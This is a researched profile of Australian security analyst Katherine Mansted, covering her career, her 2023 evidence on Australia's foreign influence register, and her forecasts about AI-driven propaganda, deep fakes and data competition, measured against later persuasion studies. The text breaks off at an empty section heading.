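# Katherine Mansted: career, writing and views on AI and information warfare

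## Who is Katherine Mansted, and how did she get from law to cyber intelligence?

Katherine Mansted is an Australian national security analyst who writes about how governments use information, data and artificial intelligence against one another. She trained as a lawyer, earned a master's degree in public policy at Harvard and then worked at the National Security College of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. In about 2021 she joined CyberCX, the largest cyber security company in Australia and New Zealand, where she became executive director of cyber intelligence.

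Cyber intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about who attacks computer systems, how and why. Much of Mansted's research is on the slightly different subject of information operations, which use information, mostly online, to influence, disrupt or corrupt decisions inside another state. Australian politicians use the term in much the same way. A Parliament of Australia text on the Senate's 2022 inquiry into social media describes authoritarian states that forbid open debate on their own platforms and use those of democracies for "their information operations". The two fields overlap when an attacker's aim is political, as with Green Cicada, a network of fake accounts that her team at CyberCX reported.

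Mansted's work is worth reading partly because she was publishing on forged media and on data as a source of national power from 2018, well before text and image generators reached the general public, so readers can check her claims against later events. She also moved from writing about information operations to a job looking for them.

### Law, a minister's office and Harvard

Mansted studied at Bond University, a private university on Queensland's Gold Coast. She held a Vice-Chancellor's scholarship, earned bachelor's degrees in law and in international relations (business), and graduated with the University Medal in law, according to ANU National Security College's *Katherine Mansted*, the fullest of her published biographies. The Belfer Center's *Katherine Mansted* adds that she received first-class honours in law.

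She then held three jobs in and around the law. She was a commercial solicitor at King & Wood Mallesons, a large corporate law firm; an associate to a judge of the High Court, Australia's highest court, a post much like an American judicial clerkship; and an adviser to a federal minister. Her biographies give no years for these jobs and disagree on their order. The college lists the minister's office last, while the Belfer Center lists the court last. All three jobs came before the National Security College, and apparently before Harvard too.

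It is also unclear which minister she advised. The Lowy Institute's *Katherine Mansted* says she advised "Australia's financial services minister", while the Belfer Center refers to a Cabinet minister, as Mansted herself did in an interview, Future Women's *Meet the leaders* (2025). One person could fit both descriptions, but none of the three accounts gives a name. The interview also gives some idea of what she took from the job. Asked what she would change as prime minister, she chose the relationship between ministers and their departments. Ministers work in their electorates or in Parliament House, far from the officials who serve them, and Mansted, a former ministerial adviser herself, said their political advisers can also insulate them from the bureaucracy.

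The first firm date in Mansted's career is 2016, when she won a scholarship to Harvard from the General Sir John Monash Foundation, which sends Australian graduates to universities abroad. The foundation's *Katherine Mansted* lists the award as the Roth/Segal John Monash Harvard scholarship and the degree as a Master of Public Policy. She studied at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. The degree normally takes two years, which fits the date of her next post in Australia.

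Mansted also held a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the Kennedy School's research centre for security, technology and foreign policy. The post was non-resident, so she could hold it from Australia. The center says she studied how the information revolution affects older systems such as democracy, national defence and international relations, and mentions her publications on internet privacy and cyber-enabled foreign interference in Australia. In this period she also wrote papers with Eric Rosenbach on how democracies should compete over information and data. This work moved her from law into security analysis, but she kept a lawyer's interest in definitions, and much of her later argument is about where to draw them and who falls outside them.

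### The National Security College

The ANU National Security College is a joint venture of the university and the federal government. It teaches officials and graduate students, works on policy and holds public events. In March 2026 it released the findings of a two-year project that asked Australians what they think about security, according to its *Message from the Head of College* (2026).

Mansted appears to have joined the college in October 2018. LittleSis' *Katherine Mansted has a position (Senior Fellow, Practice of National Security)*, an entry in a crowd-sourced database, gives that date for her later title of senior fellow, but she began as a senior research officer. She then became senior adviser for public policy and led the college's public policy team before becoming a senior fellow.

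Most of her biographies are undated, but the overlapping posts in them give a rough order. The Lowy Institute lists her as both senior adviser at the college and Belfer fellow. In the Monash Foundation's biography she is still senior adviser, but now also has a non-resident fellowship at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, a think tank on transatlantic affairs. She was a fellow in its Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme that studies how authoritarian states interfere in democracies. By the time of Policy Forum's *Katherine Mansted*, she was a senior fellow and had joined CyberCX. She still held the German Marshall Fund fellowship, but her Belfer fellowship had ended. The college's own page lists both fellowships as past positions.

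Mansted continued her academic work after moving into business. As a senior fellow, she lectured in the college's master's programme in national security policy and taught short courses for serving security officials, according to LittleSis. She co-hosted the *National Security Podcast*, and at some point she also lectured in cyber security and international relations at Bond, her old university. She gave her best-documented evidence to parliament as a senior fellow, not as a CyberCX executive.

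### What she told parliament in 2023

On 21 February 2023 Mansted appeared before the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which was reviewing the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme. The committee's notice of 20 February, Parliament of Australia's *Public hearing to hear from experts on foreign influence laws* (2023), listed her as an expert witness alongside the former prime minister Malcolm Turnbull. She spoke by video link, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of witnesses at public hearing*, and its *Public Hearings* page links to the official transcript. The Monash Foundation's text, written while she was still senior adviser, already mentions her involvement in several parliamentary inquiries.

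The scheme is a public register meant to keep lawful foreign influence visible. Since December 2018, anyone who lobbies or campaigns in federal politics on behalf of a foreign government, a foreign political organisation or a body tied to one has had to register, unless an exemption applies. The most serious failures to register carry up to five years in prison. The law is based on a distinction between foreign influence and foreign interference. Foreign influence is any attempt by one state to affect another's politics, economy or society, and much of it is lawful and open. Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive, and is a crime under Australian law.

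Mansted told the committee that the register was not working. By the account in The New Daily's *Concerns foreign interference slipping under radar* (2023), she said people saw it as a name-and-shame list that made no distinction between authoritarian states such as China and Australia's democratic allies. They did not see it as "a democratic bulwark", partly because the enforcement regime failed to capture the right information. She also said that some organisations had changed their governance to stay off the register, "by adding extra layers of complexity" and by hiding relationships. She asked for four things:

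- a tighter legal definition
- a scheme that reflects the difference between authoritarian influence and democratic practice
- an accessible portal
- a regulator with enough resources to enforce the rules

The complaint about governance relates to the definition in *Scheme establishment and operation*, a chapter of the Australian parliamentary committee's final report. A company counted as related to a foreign government if the government held more than 15 per cent of its shares or votes, the government could appoint at least a fifth of its board, its directors were accustomed or obliged to follow the government's wishes, or the government had "total or substantial control" in some other way. Only the last two tests applied to bodies that were not companies. An organisation that narrowly met the definition could restructure to fall outside it.

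The same chapter describes such a case, though Mansted is not reported to have raised it. In February 2021 the Attorney-General's Department, which runs the register, issued a provisional notice declaring the Confucius Institute at the University of Sydney, part of a Chinese-backed network of language and culture centres, to be related to a foreign government. A month later the department withdrew the notice because the institute had changed its governance arrangements and, on the information available, no longer met the definition. This doesn't prove that the institute made the changes to avoid the declaration.

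The department's figures support her on enforcement as well. By 1 February 2023, after more than four years, 106 people and organisations had registered. Officials had issued 24 demands for information and two provisional notices, only one of which became final, and nobody had been prosecuted. The figures also give some support to her point about allies, since the largest numbers of registered activities after China's involved Japan and the United States.

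The committee tabled its report, with 14 recommendations, on 27 March 2024, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security report*. Its conclusions, set out in the Parliament of Australia's *Committee comment*, were close to Mansted's on most points. The committee called the law "largely ineffective". It wanted the definition to cover control through chains of holding companies and subsidiaries of any length. It also wanted to replace "total or substantial control" with a test of whether the foreign power can direct an entity's activities in whole or in part, and proposed letting officials register an organisation that refuses to register itself.

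The committee only partly accepted the distinction between authoritarian and democratic states. It kept the law "country-agnostic", so the same duties apply whichever state is behind the activity. It reasoned that if the law listed particular countries, every state left off the list would see Australia as an easier target. Officials could still prioritise authoritarian states when deciding whom to investigate. By contrast, the bill behind Britain's National Security Act 2023 proposed a stricter tier of registration for foreign powers that the Home Secretary names with parliament's approval. Mansted's evidence, as reported, doesn't make clear whether she wanted a legal distinction of that kind or only a change in how the scheme was run and explained, so she and the committee may have disagreed less than it seems.

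The changes to the definition came from the department's own suggestions, and other witnesses made criticisms that overlapped with Mansted's, so the report should not be attributed to her. George Williams, then a law professor at the University of New South Wales, told the same hearing that the register covered too much in one respect and too little in another. The committee did take some of its vocabulary from Mansted. It quoted her account of how states influence one another, by coercion, inducement or persuasion, and her phrase "grey zone" for influence that is lawful but still runs against Australian values, interests or sovereignty. The grey zone idea came from her earlier paper on foreign interference.

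### CyberCX and its new owner

CyberCX sells security services to companies and governments, from testing their defences to responding when someone breaks in. According to Capital Brief's *Accenture to acquire Sydney's CyberCX*, it began in 2019 as a merger of 12 smaller companies, with money from the private equity firm BGH Capital.

Mansted probably joined in 2021, but her biographers don't give a month. SecurityBrief Australia's *Katherine Mansted stories* includes an item of 23 December 2021 on how badly government bodies manage cyber risk, which is consistent with the new job but doesn't establish when it began. Policy Forum lists her as director of cyber intelligence. Keynote Entertainment's *Katherine Mansted*, a speakers' agency page, gives her title as "Director of Cyber Intelligence and Public Policy", which reflects some of her work at the college. Later pages call her executive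 director, and the United States Studies Centre's *Katherine Mansted* describes her as head of the company's global intelligence practice.

In the Future Women interview, she said her proudest achievement was building that team, CyberCX Intelligence. She said women made up more than half of its staff and leaders, in an industry where the average is around 25 per cent. She also credited former bosses with encouraging "a career 180 to a totally new field", but didn't say which move she meant.

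The company was sold while she was there. On 15 August 2025 CyberCX (2025) announced that Accenture, the Dublin-based consulting group, had agreed to buy it. CyberCX had about 1,400 staff, and the deal was Accenture's largest cyber security purchase to that date. Neither side published a price. The *Australian Financial Review* put it above A$1 billion (about US$650 million), and Bloomberg's *Accenture Acquires Australian Cybersecurity Firm CyberCX* (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Accenture to Buy Australian Cybersecurity Firm CyberCX for Reported $650 Million* (2025) both repeated the figure. The sale had evidently gone through by 3 March 2026, when CyberCX (2026) described itself in a press release as "part of Accenture".

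CyberCX, Mansted's employer, kept its name and business but is no longer independent. Policy Forum had called it Australia's largest independent cyber security company, and it is now part of a multinational that advises governments and corporations around the world. Her team's reports deserve the same scrutiny as any seller's research, as they did before the change of owner, because CyberCX sells protection against the threats its analysts describe.

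It is unclear whether Mansted still runs the intelligence team in late 2026. The most recent dated evidence is a Future Women interview from 13 November 2025, three months after the sale was announced, which calls her executive director. The Monash Foundation and the United States Studies Centre also give her that title, but their pages are undated and could predate the change of owner.

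## How did she expect AI to change propaganda and deception?

Mansted set out her expectations in two papers. She wrote the first with Eric Rosenbach, co-director of the Belfer Center, and it came out in October 2018. The best-known information operation was then still Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which relied heavily on human labour. People wrote the posts, and simple bots (automated accounts) helped spread them. *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?* (Rosenbach and Mansted, 2018) treated such campaigns as prototypes of what AI would make possible.

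They thought democracies had four weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit. Citizens lacked good ways to tell fact from fiction, because any person or bot could join a debate on social media and the institutions that used to supply agreed facts had not adapted. Election campaigns were long and conducted through the media, so an attacker had months to plan and adjust an operation. Technology companies had gained great power over people's opinions and decisions without a matching sense of public duty. The government could not oversee or coordinate a response, because information operations fell between the public and private sectors.

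Rosenbach and Mansted's best example is the failure to coordinate before the 2016 US election. American intelligence agencies knew that Russia was becoming more aggressive and had tried out its tools in Ukraine. Researchers had reported similar tools in Syria, and many campaign staff and technologists knew that Google and Facebook advertised their ability to influence voters, but nobody put all this together in time. Authoritarian governments looked safer because they control their own media and platforms, though Rosenbach and Mansted suspected that this control made them more brittle in the long run.

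### Profiles, bots and forgeries

Rosenbach and Mansted expected AI to help attackers in three ways, one of which was tailoring propaganda to individuals. An attacker would build, buy or steal a profile of nearly every citizen, and machine learning would fill the gaps by inferring personality, political and religious beliefs, sexual preference and even passing moods. The attacker would then pick the people most open to influence and send each a message based on their beliefs and vulnerabilities. Russian operatives had already done a crude version of this by posting divisive material in Facebook groups for both supporters and opponents of Black Lives Matter. Personalized messages are also hard to counter because each reaches few people and soon disappears.

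She also expected bots to start writing their own messages. In 2018 they mostly repeated what people had written, and AI could hold a conversation only within narrow limits. Once software could produce original text and adjust it to the reader's mood, adding one more bot or influencing one more citizen would cost almost nothing. Bots could also try a message, track how people responded and change it at once. People would still choose the objective, but leaving the tactics to machines might be cheapest and most effective.

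The third way was forged audio and video. Anyone with enough recordings of a person could already fake that person's voice convincingly, and experts thought convincing fake video was years or even months away. Rosenbach and Mansted considered small changes to real recordings more insidious than complete fabrications.

Other analysts had also warned that people surrounded by forgeries might stop believing true recordings. "We are more sanguine about this risk," Rosenbach and Mansted wrote. They expected trusted audio and video to need certificates, as trusted websites already did, perhaps verified with blockchain (a shared, tamper-resistant ledger). They thought attackers would have an advantage until that happened. Even afterwards, forgeries would remain dangerous in an international crisis, when news spreads fast and leaders have to decide quickly.

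Their proposals for social media were modest compared with the forecast. They asked Congress to hold online political advertisements to at least the same disclosure rules as those in traditional media, and to make platforms label bots run by foreign actors and let users block them. They also wanted companies to change algorithms that promote controversial posts because those posts get clicks. The rest of their strategy extended well beyond social media and included deterrence and data protection.

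If AI makes bots harder to detect, as forecast, a labelling law will mainly catch the clumsy ones, and people may more readily mistake an unlabelled bot for a human. Rosenbach and Mansted saw part of this problem. They limited the labelling duty to accounts that a platform could reasonably identify as bots, and hoped it would push companies to keep up with research on detection. Advertising disclosure is narrower still because it covers paid messages but not free posts from inauthentic accounts, which hide who runs them and pose as ordinary users.

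### Why "good enough" was enough

Mansted wrote about forgery again in April 2020, with Hannah Smith, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. *Weaponised deep fakes* (Smith and Mansted, 2020) opens with a software-generated foreword and author's portrait, which took them about five minutes to make with free tools. The foreword came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and is readable but rather vague.

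A deep fake is a forged image, video, recording or text made with deep learning, a kind of AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data. One method that Smith and Mansted described is the generative adversarial network, which sets two neural networks against each other. The generator produces a fake, such as a face, and the discriminator judges whether a sample is real or fake. Each network improves in response to the other over thousands or millions of rounds, until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The method suits images especially well. GPT-2 instead learns to predict the next word in a text.

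Smith and Mansted did not think the quality of fakes was the main danger. They compared deep fakes with cheap fakes, which people make with ordinary editing. In May 2019 someone slowed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to 75 per cent of its speed, so that she seemed to be slurring her words. Experts and some ordinary viewers quickly recognised the fake, but it still went viral and her opponents used it. Cheap fakes are older than the internet. In 1983 members of the British punk band Crass spliced speeches by Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan into a telephone call that never took place.

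Deep learning made deception faster and cheaper, which Smith and Mansted thought mattered most for text. Readers expect comments under an article to be careless, so even a poor machine-written one can pass as human. Smith and Mansted cited a machine-written public submission on a health programme in Idaho that every participant in a study took for human work. Large numbers of comments can also push a subject up the rankings on social media and search engines. Fast, cheap text suits what researchers call the Russian model of propaganda, which relies more on volume and speed than on plausibility or consistency.

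Generated text and portraits could also give a fake account a history and a face. Smith and Mansted cited "Katie Jones", a LinkedIn profile with a generated portrait that intelligence operatives had allegedly used to collect information on security professionals. Researchers exposed the profile by analysing the photograph and asking Jones's supposed employer whether she worked there.

The four areas of risk in the 2020 paper were propaganda, crime, military deception in international crises, and the erosion of trust in institutions. In March 2019, for example, criminals imitated an executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000.

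Smith and Mansted doubted that a very good forgery would often change the course of an election, a court case or a war, because informed people tend to run detection tools, look for corroboration, consider its source and think before they act. They made an exception for crises that leave no time for this. A forged video could mislead a military commander about what is happening on the ground, or show soldiers committing atrocities and provoke revenge before anyone had checked it. Markets can react just as fast. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that an explosion had injured President Obama, and American share prices briefly plunged.

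They made three recommendations:

- **Detection:** governments should fund detection tools, especially for public bodies, the media and fact-checkers, and require platforms to use them.
- **Behaviour:** governments should help people to question what they see online, support trusted news outlets, set up reliable channels for crises and consider "firebreaks" such as a media blackout in the hours before an election.
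- **Authentication:** governments and industry should agree on digital watermarks and on stronger records of who has handled a file.

Smith and Mansted said that the makers of sophisticated fakes were outpacing detection, and that even a perfect detector would do little against material that people share because it makes them angry. Authentication instead marks what is genuine. They compared it with the response to photocopiers, when officials began to certify copies and banks adopted new kinds of banknote.

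### From calm to concern about trust

In 2018 Rosenbach and Mansted mentioned the loss of belief in true information mainly to play it down, but in the 2020 paper Smith and Mansted treated it as one of the four main risks. They gave the example of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who appeared in a video to answer rumours about his health. His opponents dismissed the video as a deep fake, and that false allegation may have helped to provoke an attempted coup. People's knowledge that deep fakes existed was enough to cast doubt on a real recording.

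Smith and Mansted connected this to the "liar's dividend". The term usually means the benefit a liar gets from being able to call real evidence fake, but Smith and Mansted used it for the related problem that debunking one falsehood can make people doubt everything else. This complicates their own recommendations, since better detection exposes more fakes. They therefore urged governments to reassure the public early, in case panic did more harm than the forgeries.

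Mansted's preferred remedy hardly changed. Both papers predict that certificates for digital content will improve over time, but the later one says they will reduce the risk only "in part" and gives governments a key role in getting people to use them. The later judgement seems better, because a certificate can support a genuine video, but people who already distrust the issuer have no reason to accept it. Bongo's opponents, for example, were unlikely to trust a certificate from his government.

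### The price of a troll's shift

The forecast about cost is the easiest to check. Smith and Mansted cited an account of work at the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind much of Russia's 2016 campaign. Its staff allegedly worked 12-hour shifts with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each, or at least 27,000 characters in all.

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that averages about four characters of English by the rule of thumb in Puter's *Claude API Pricing*. At that rate, the whole shift's text comes to 6,750 tokens. Anthropic's product page for a small, cheap model, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists prices from US$0.10 per million tokens read and US$0.50 per million written. According to the page, the model's newer way of dividing text produces about 30 per cent more tokens than an earlier version did. That raises the total to roughly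 8,800 tokens, which would cost less than half a US cent.

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the model also has to process the text it is replying to. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that users also pay for the model's reasoning, which they cannot switch off. If each comment needed 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of reasoning, the shift would cost about five cents. A thousand shifts a day for a month would cost roughly US$1,600, assuming the model complied.

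Mansted was right that machine-written propaganda would cost almost nothing per comment, but that doesn't make a whole campaign cheap, let alone effective. The Internet Research Agency's monthly budget for interfering in American politics was about US$1.25 million, and text is only part of what such an operation needs. Russian operatives also bought advertisements on Facebook and Google and worked inside the United States. Somebody still has to create accounts, choose targets and replace the accounts that platforms remove.

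### What the experiments found

Personalisation has the weakest support of the three mechanisms in the 2018 paper. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two used such data in training, along with nine further facts such as age, ideology and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, and never more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

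Findings on personalisation conflict, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. Rosenbach and Mansted also expected attackers to find the most susceptible people. The 2025 experiment tested only how well a model fits its message to someone already in the conversation, so it doesn't show whether they were right about targeting.

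The evidence better supports their idea of bots that learn from experience. The same researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This increased a small, freely available model's effect on opinion from about six points to about nine, level with a much larger commercial model. The most advanced models gained less than a point on average. Bots can evidently improve by trial and error, and groups that can afford only small models may benefit most.

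The 2018 paper also predicted that AI would get better at persuading people, and strong evidence supports this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had either an AI or a human try to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 text conversations. On political issues, AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

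AI won through volume, which is close to what Smith and Mansted had argued about propaganda. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. However, these were private conversations, which the 2025 study found 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, so the results probably overstate what a bot could do in a comment thread.

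AI can also mislead effectively when someone tells it to. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with models instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But later corrections reversed the increase in belief, an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the models' case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for it. Neither of Mansted's papers gave much weight to the possibility that AI companies would restrict their tools, though an attacker can avoid such restrictions by running an open model.

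In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Covert persuasion, which is closer to what Mansted feared, has produced much smaller effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by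 21. The experiment covered one policy and one chatbot per person, so it does not rule out a campaign that surrounds people with hundreds of false voices, but it suggests that covert persuaders struggle to get enough of people's attention.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns in the United States experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. Covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations. It is much less clear whether this changes many minds. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that despite striking results in studies, there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. This lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt the effect of covert operations than that of open campaigning, because a successful covert operation goes unnoticed. Still, Mansted's forecasts about what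 AI can produce have held up better than her forecasts about its effect on voters.

### Fraud and authentication

The 2020 warning about crime was right about the kind of attack, though the scale of such attacks is hard to judge. In *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, deepfake researcher Muhammad Irfan cites the International AI Safety Report 2026. The report found that criminals use general-purpose AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and extortion, but that systematic data on how common and serious these harms are remains limited. The €220,000 theft was an early example of this kind of fraud, but it doesn't show how fast the crime has grown.

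Authentication has developed roughly as both papers predicted. The main technical standard, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically protected record to a file, showing where it came from and how it may have been changed. This is closer to the website certificates in Rosenbach and Mansted's comparison than to a blockchain. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, supports more types of file, but uptake depends on how many cameras, editing programs and platforms create the record, keep it and show it to users.

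Irfan also warns against mistaking provenance for truth. A provenance record can show which device made a video and what happened to the file afterwards, but not whether the scene was staged or the caption is false. When a decision is urgent, the record may be missing or nobody may check it. He wants institutions to practise for this, with rules that delay a payment or an emergency order until someone has confirmed it through a separate channel. Mansted and her co-authors had identified the same weak point in 2018 and 2020, but most of their remedies dealt with the content rather than the procedures of the people who have to act on it.

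## How did she think democracies should compete over information and resist interference?

Eric Rosenbach, who wrote the 2018 paper with Mansted, had been a US Assistant Secretary of Defense before he became co-director of the Belfer Center, and in their joint work they advise the US government rather than Australia's. In 2018 they treated data mainly as a tool for propaganda. In *The Geopolitics of Information*, which the Belfer Center published on 28 May 2019, they went much further and called information the most consequential resource that states now compete for. In her own 2021 paper, Mansted turned to Australia and to foreign influence that breaks no law.

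### Why states hoard data

Rosenbach and Mansted describe information power as a state's ability to use information to influence others, create wealth, make better decisions than its rivals and communicate quickly and securely. For most of history, communication mattered most. During the Napoleonic Wars, for example, the British admiral Lord Cochrane destroyed French semaphore towers along the Mediterranean coast. Decision-makers also had more information than they could process. The 1880 US census asked only 26 questions, but the results took eight years to work through. Machine learning eases that limit and works better with more data, so governments now have a reason to want nearly every kind of data.

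This upset the division of information into three types that the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had made in 1998. Free information, as Rosenbach and Mansted summarise it, was what people willingly gave away about themselves online. Commercial information, such as intellectual property, mattered only to businesses, and strategic information, such as state secrets, was the only type that mattered to governments. Rosenbach and Mansted thought that all three types could now be strategic. An army can adapt software that tags friends in photographs to identify combatants, and company data on health or logistics can train military systems. Spies have always wanted to know about leaders' private lives, but they can now use personal data in bulk. Chinese hackers stole the files of people who had gone through US government security checks, four million by the 2019 paper's count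 and more than 22 million according to a later article.

They were probably right that the old categories had blurred, but anything can be called "potentially strategic", so the term gives officials little help in deciding what to protect first.

If data is power, states will hoard it. Rosenbach and Mansted called this policy information mercantilism. More data lets a company build a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Leaders such as India's Narendra Modi applied the same logic to countries. China limited foreign companies' access to its data, and Russia and India passed data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. States can also gain by stealing data. Rosenbach and Mansted thought the evidence pointed to China in the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting company, which exposed at least 143 million people.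 China had a motive because its banks and insurers had less customer data than their American counterparts.

Rosenbach and Mansted also expected more data integrity attacks, in which an attacker alters data so that decisions based on it go wrong. Their example is Stuxnet, malware that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction while feeding false readings to the monitoring software. As markets, courts and armed forces rely more on software, such attacks have more targets, and even a false suspicion of tampering could destroy confidence. Stuxnet is an imperfect example, because the false readings hid the sabotage rather than caused it. It is also awkward in a paper about threats to democracies, because Mansted called it America's attack in an essay from about the same time, *The Revenge of Geography in Cyberspace* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019). She and Rosenbach don't say in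 the paper who was responsible.

She mainly argued in the essay that borders still matter online. Cables, routers and data centres are on the territory of states, which have physical and legal power over them. The US National Security Agency believed it had a home advantage because most internet traffic passed through America, while China built its censorship system into equipment on its own soil. Digital systems also run more of the physical world than they used to, so a country that supplies them gains a presence abroad. Mansted cited research that found Chinese technology companies were involved in 52 projects for 5G mobile networks in 34 countries. States also pursue old quarrels online, as China does with Taiwan. She advised leaders not to think of this as uncharted territory. Her view here is calmer than the one in her paper with Rosenbach, where information power changes the nature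 of the state.

### Privacy as a security measure

Rosenbach and Mansted's most distinctive proposal was to make privacy a national security priority. They argued that foreign intelligence services would go after American companies' datasets to train AI and improve their propaganda, so data that a company guards badly is also a resource for the other side. Schneier on Security's *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019) summarises the conventional view of the time, which was that China would build more powerful AI because America limits the collection of its citizens' data and China doesn't. Rosenbach and Mansted agreed that data was valuable but drew a different conclusion.

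In 2018 they called for a national data protection law, complaining that even the costly Equifax breach had not changed most companies' attitudes. By 2019 they were proposing a single federal law to replace the patchwork of state and industry rules, borrowing from California's new act and, with reservations, from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They also wanted the government to encourage strong encryption, limit foreign ownership of data-rich companies and admit more skilled workers. They wanted Congress to consider new antitrust legislation, partly for security reasons, since a monopoly is a single point of failure. They wrote that in 2016 Facebook's business decisions had been the only barrier between Russian disinformation and the American public.

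*Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version of the argument later in 2019, and the full text of that version survives in Al Majalla as *How to Win the Battle Over Data*. It mainly criticizes American strategists for protecting routers and servers but underestimating the information those machines carry. Rosenbach and Mansted also proposed a public campaign to expose bribery, hired hackers and election interference by China and Russia.

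None of these pieces settles the trade-off between privacy and data collection. If larger datasets make better AI, strict consent rules weaken it by limiting data collection. Rosenbach and Mansted neither estimated this effect nor compared it with the losses from theft.

### How hard to hit back

Their advice on deterrence changed most. In 2018 Rosenbach and Mansted wanted the president and other leaders to declare that information operations or cyberattacks against America and its allies would bring a response. The response could use any tool of foreign policy but "should always include some aspect of an incisive information operation". They conceded in a footnote that the United States was not organised for this and would probably need a new task force drawn from the intelligence agencies, the military and the Department of Homeland Security.

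Seven months later they were more careful, arguing that cyber operations should disable the attacker's networks and systems, within international law, rather than rely on counter-propaganda or manipulation. They still wanted leaders to warn that an attack would put a hostile regime's control of information at risk, but not to do so lightly, and they called for research into how such contests escalate. In the *Foreign Affairs* article they left out that caution and threatened "serious retaliation", so their advice didn't move steadily towards restraint, although a magazine article has less room for qualifications. In a later paper, *The Domestic Security Grey Zone*, Mansted (2021) noted that threats of punishment may be poorly suited to covert pressure short of war, and that making attacks fail and building resilience may work better.

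All the threats in the joint work rest on Rosenbach and Mansted's claim that information authoritarians are brittle. This was their term for governments that control their people through data, censorship and surveillance. In a democracy, many independent groups spread reliable information and debunk propaganda. Rosenbach and Mansted thought that a government that depends on central control has no such support, so even a small breach could threaten its survival.

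The claim is plausible, but they gave no case in which outside information brought such a government down, and they described China's censorship as the most sophisticated national system in history. A government's brittleness is also a reason not to make the threat. They wrote that information authoritarians may come to value control of information as highly as physical security, which makes accidental escalation more likely. In 2015 Chinese hackers launched a huge attack on GitHub, an American code-sharing site that hosted tools for evading Chinese censorship. A government that reacts this way to censorship-evasion tools may react much more violently to a deliberate attempt to break its control.

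### Does the country with the most data win?

Much of the 2019 advice is based on the assumption that data determines who leads in AI. Rosenbach and Mansted wrote that it no longer took a prodigy to write a good learning algorithm, and that developers mostly needed large amounts of high-quality data. They cited a former Baidu executive who expected China's vast online population to make the country the world's leading technological power. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021) made a similar argument and concluded that China was winning.

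Two months before the Belfer Center paper, Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published a different view of data. *The False Appeal of Data Nationalism* (2019) attacks data localisation, and Rosenbach and Mansted also warned against protectionism, but two of its points weaken the idea of a zero-sum race. Unlike oil, data used by one country is still available to others. Data is also worth little until skilled people analyse it, so the country with the most data may not gain the most from it. Cory accepted that larger training sets generally make machine learning more valuable, so part of the premise still holds.

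He disagreed with them more on privacy, since he wanted governments to avoid "overly burdensome" data protection rules. He also denied that the location of data affects its value. Mansted's essay on geography suggests a partial answer, because a server's location may matter a great deal to the local spy agency even if it has little effect on a company's profits.

The larger gap in the 2019 paper is computing power. Its proposals cover broadband, visas, encryption and antitrust, but not the supply of chips used to train AI. Surasky (2025), in *Data Geopolitics*, names computing power and data as the two major pillars of AI, though this is a blogger's judgement. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a Georgetown University report that disputes that the military with the most data wins. Data therefore looks necessary but not decisive.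 This weakens the paper's forecasts about China more than its privacy proposal, because stolen personal files are useful for blackmail and espionage whoever leads in AI.

American policy has since moved towards treating data as a strategic resource, and the United States now restricts some transfers of data abroad. In *America Used to Own the Internet. Now It’s Running Scared*, Guggenberger (2026) interprets these restrictions as a sign of weakness in great-power competition.

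### Between influence and interference

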